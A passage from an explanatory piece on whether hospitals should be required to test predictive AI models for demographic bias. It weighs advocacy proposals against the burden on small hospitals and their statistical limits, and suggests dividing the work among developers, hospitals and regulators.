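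The survey results strengthen the case for mandatory checks. Five years after the 2019 audit, fewer than a third of independent hospitals with predictive AI had tested most of their models for bias, and that share had hardly risen in a year. In *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), the American Hospital Association welcomes most hospitals' evaluation of their tools but sees the varying depth of those evaluations as a reason for clearer governance.

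Some groups want legal requirements. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, supports mandatory model cards that show how an algorithm performs across demographic groups, according to a framework described by Digital Health Insights. It also proposes quarterly plain-language reports so that patients and clinicians can see how AI systems perform in practice.

The main objection to mandatory checks is the burden on small hospitals. Healthcare Dive notes that hospitals using AI must set up governance and keep monitoring their tools in case performance declines. Only half of critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, used predictive AI in 2024. Mandatory checks could discourage others from adopting it, and their patients would then miss any benefit the models bring.

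Small hospitals also have too few patients for a useful test. Suppose one admits 1,000 patients a year, 100 of them from a minority group, and 15 of those 100 are readmitted. If a model identified nine of the 15, its estimated success rate for the group would be 60%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 80%. The hospital could pay for the test and still not know whether the model worked as well for that group as for other patients.

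This is a good argument against making every hospital test every model, but it doesn't justify leaving all testing voluntary. *Addressing AI Algorithmic Bias in Health Care* (2024) recommends dividing responsibility among health care facilities, developers and regulators. Developers could identify and justify each label once for all their customers. They could also test it against a reference measure, working with large health systems or groups of small hospitals that pool their data. A small hospital would then only need to check that the label suited the decision it was using the model for.

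The benefits of a mandate would also depend on which test it required. If regulators required equal false-positive rates, the hospital in the earlier example would have to flag fewer patients in group B, even though its doctors already miss more illness in that group.
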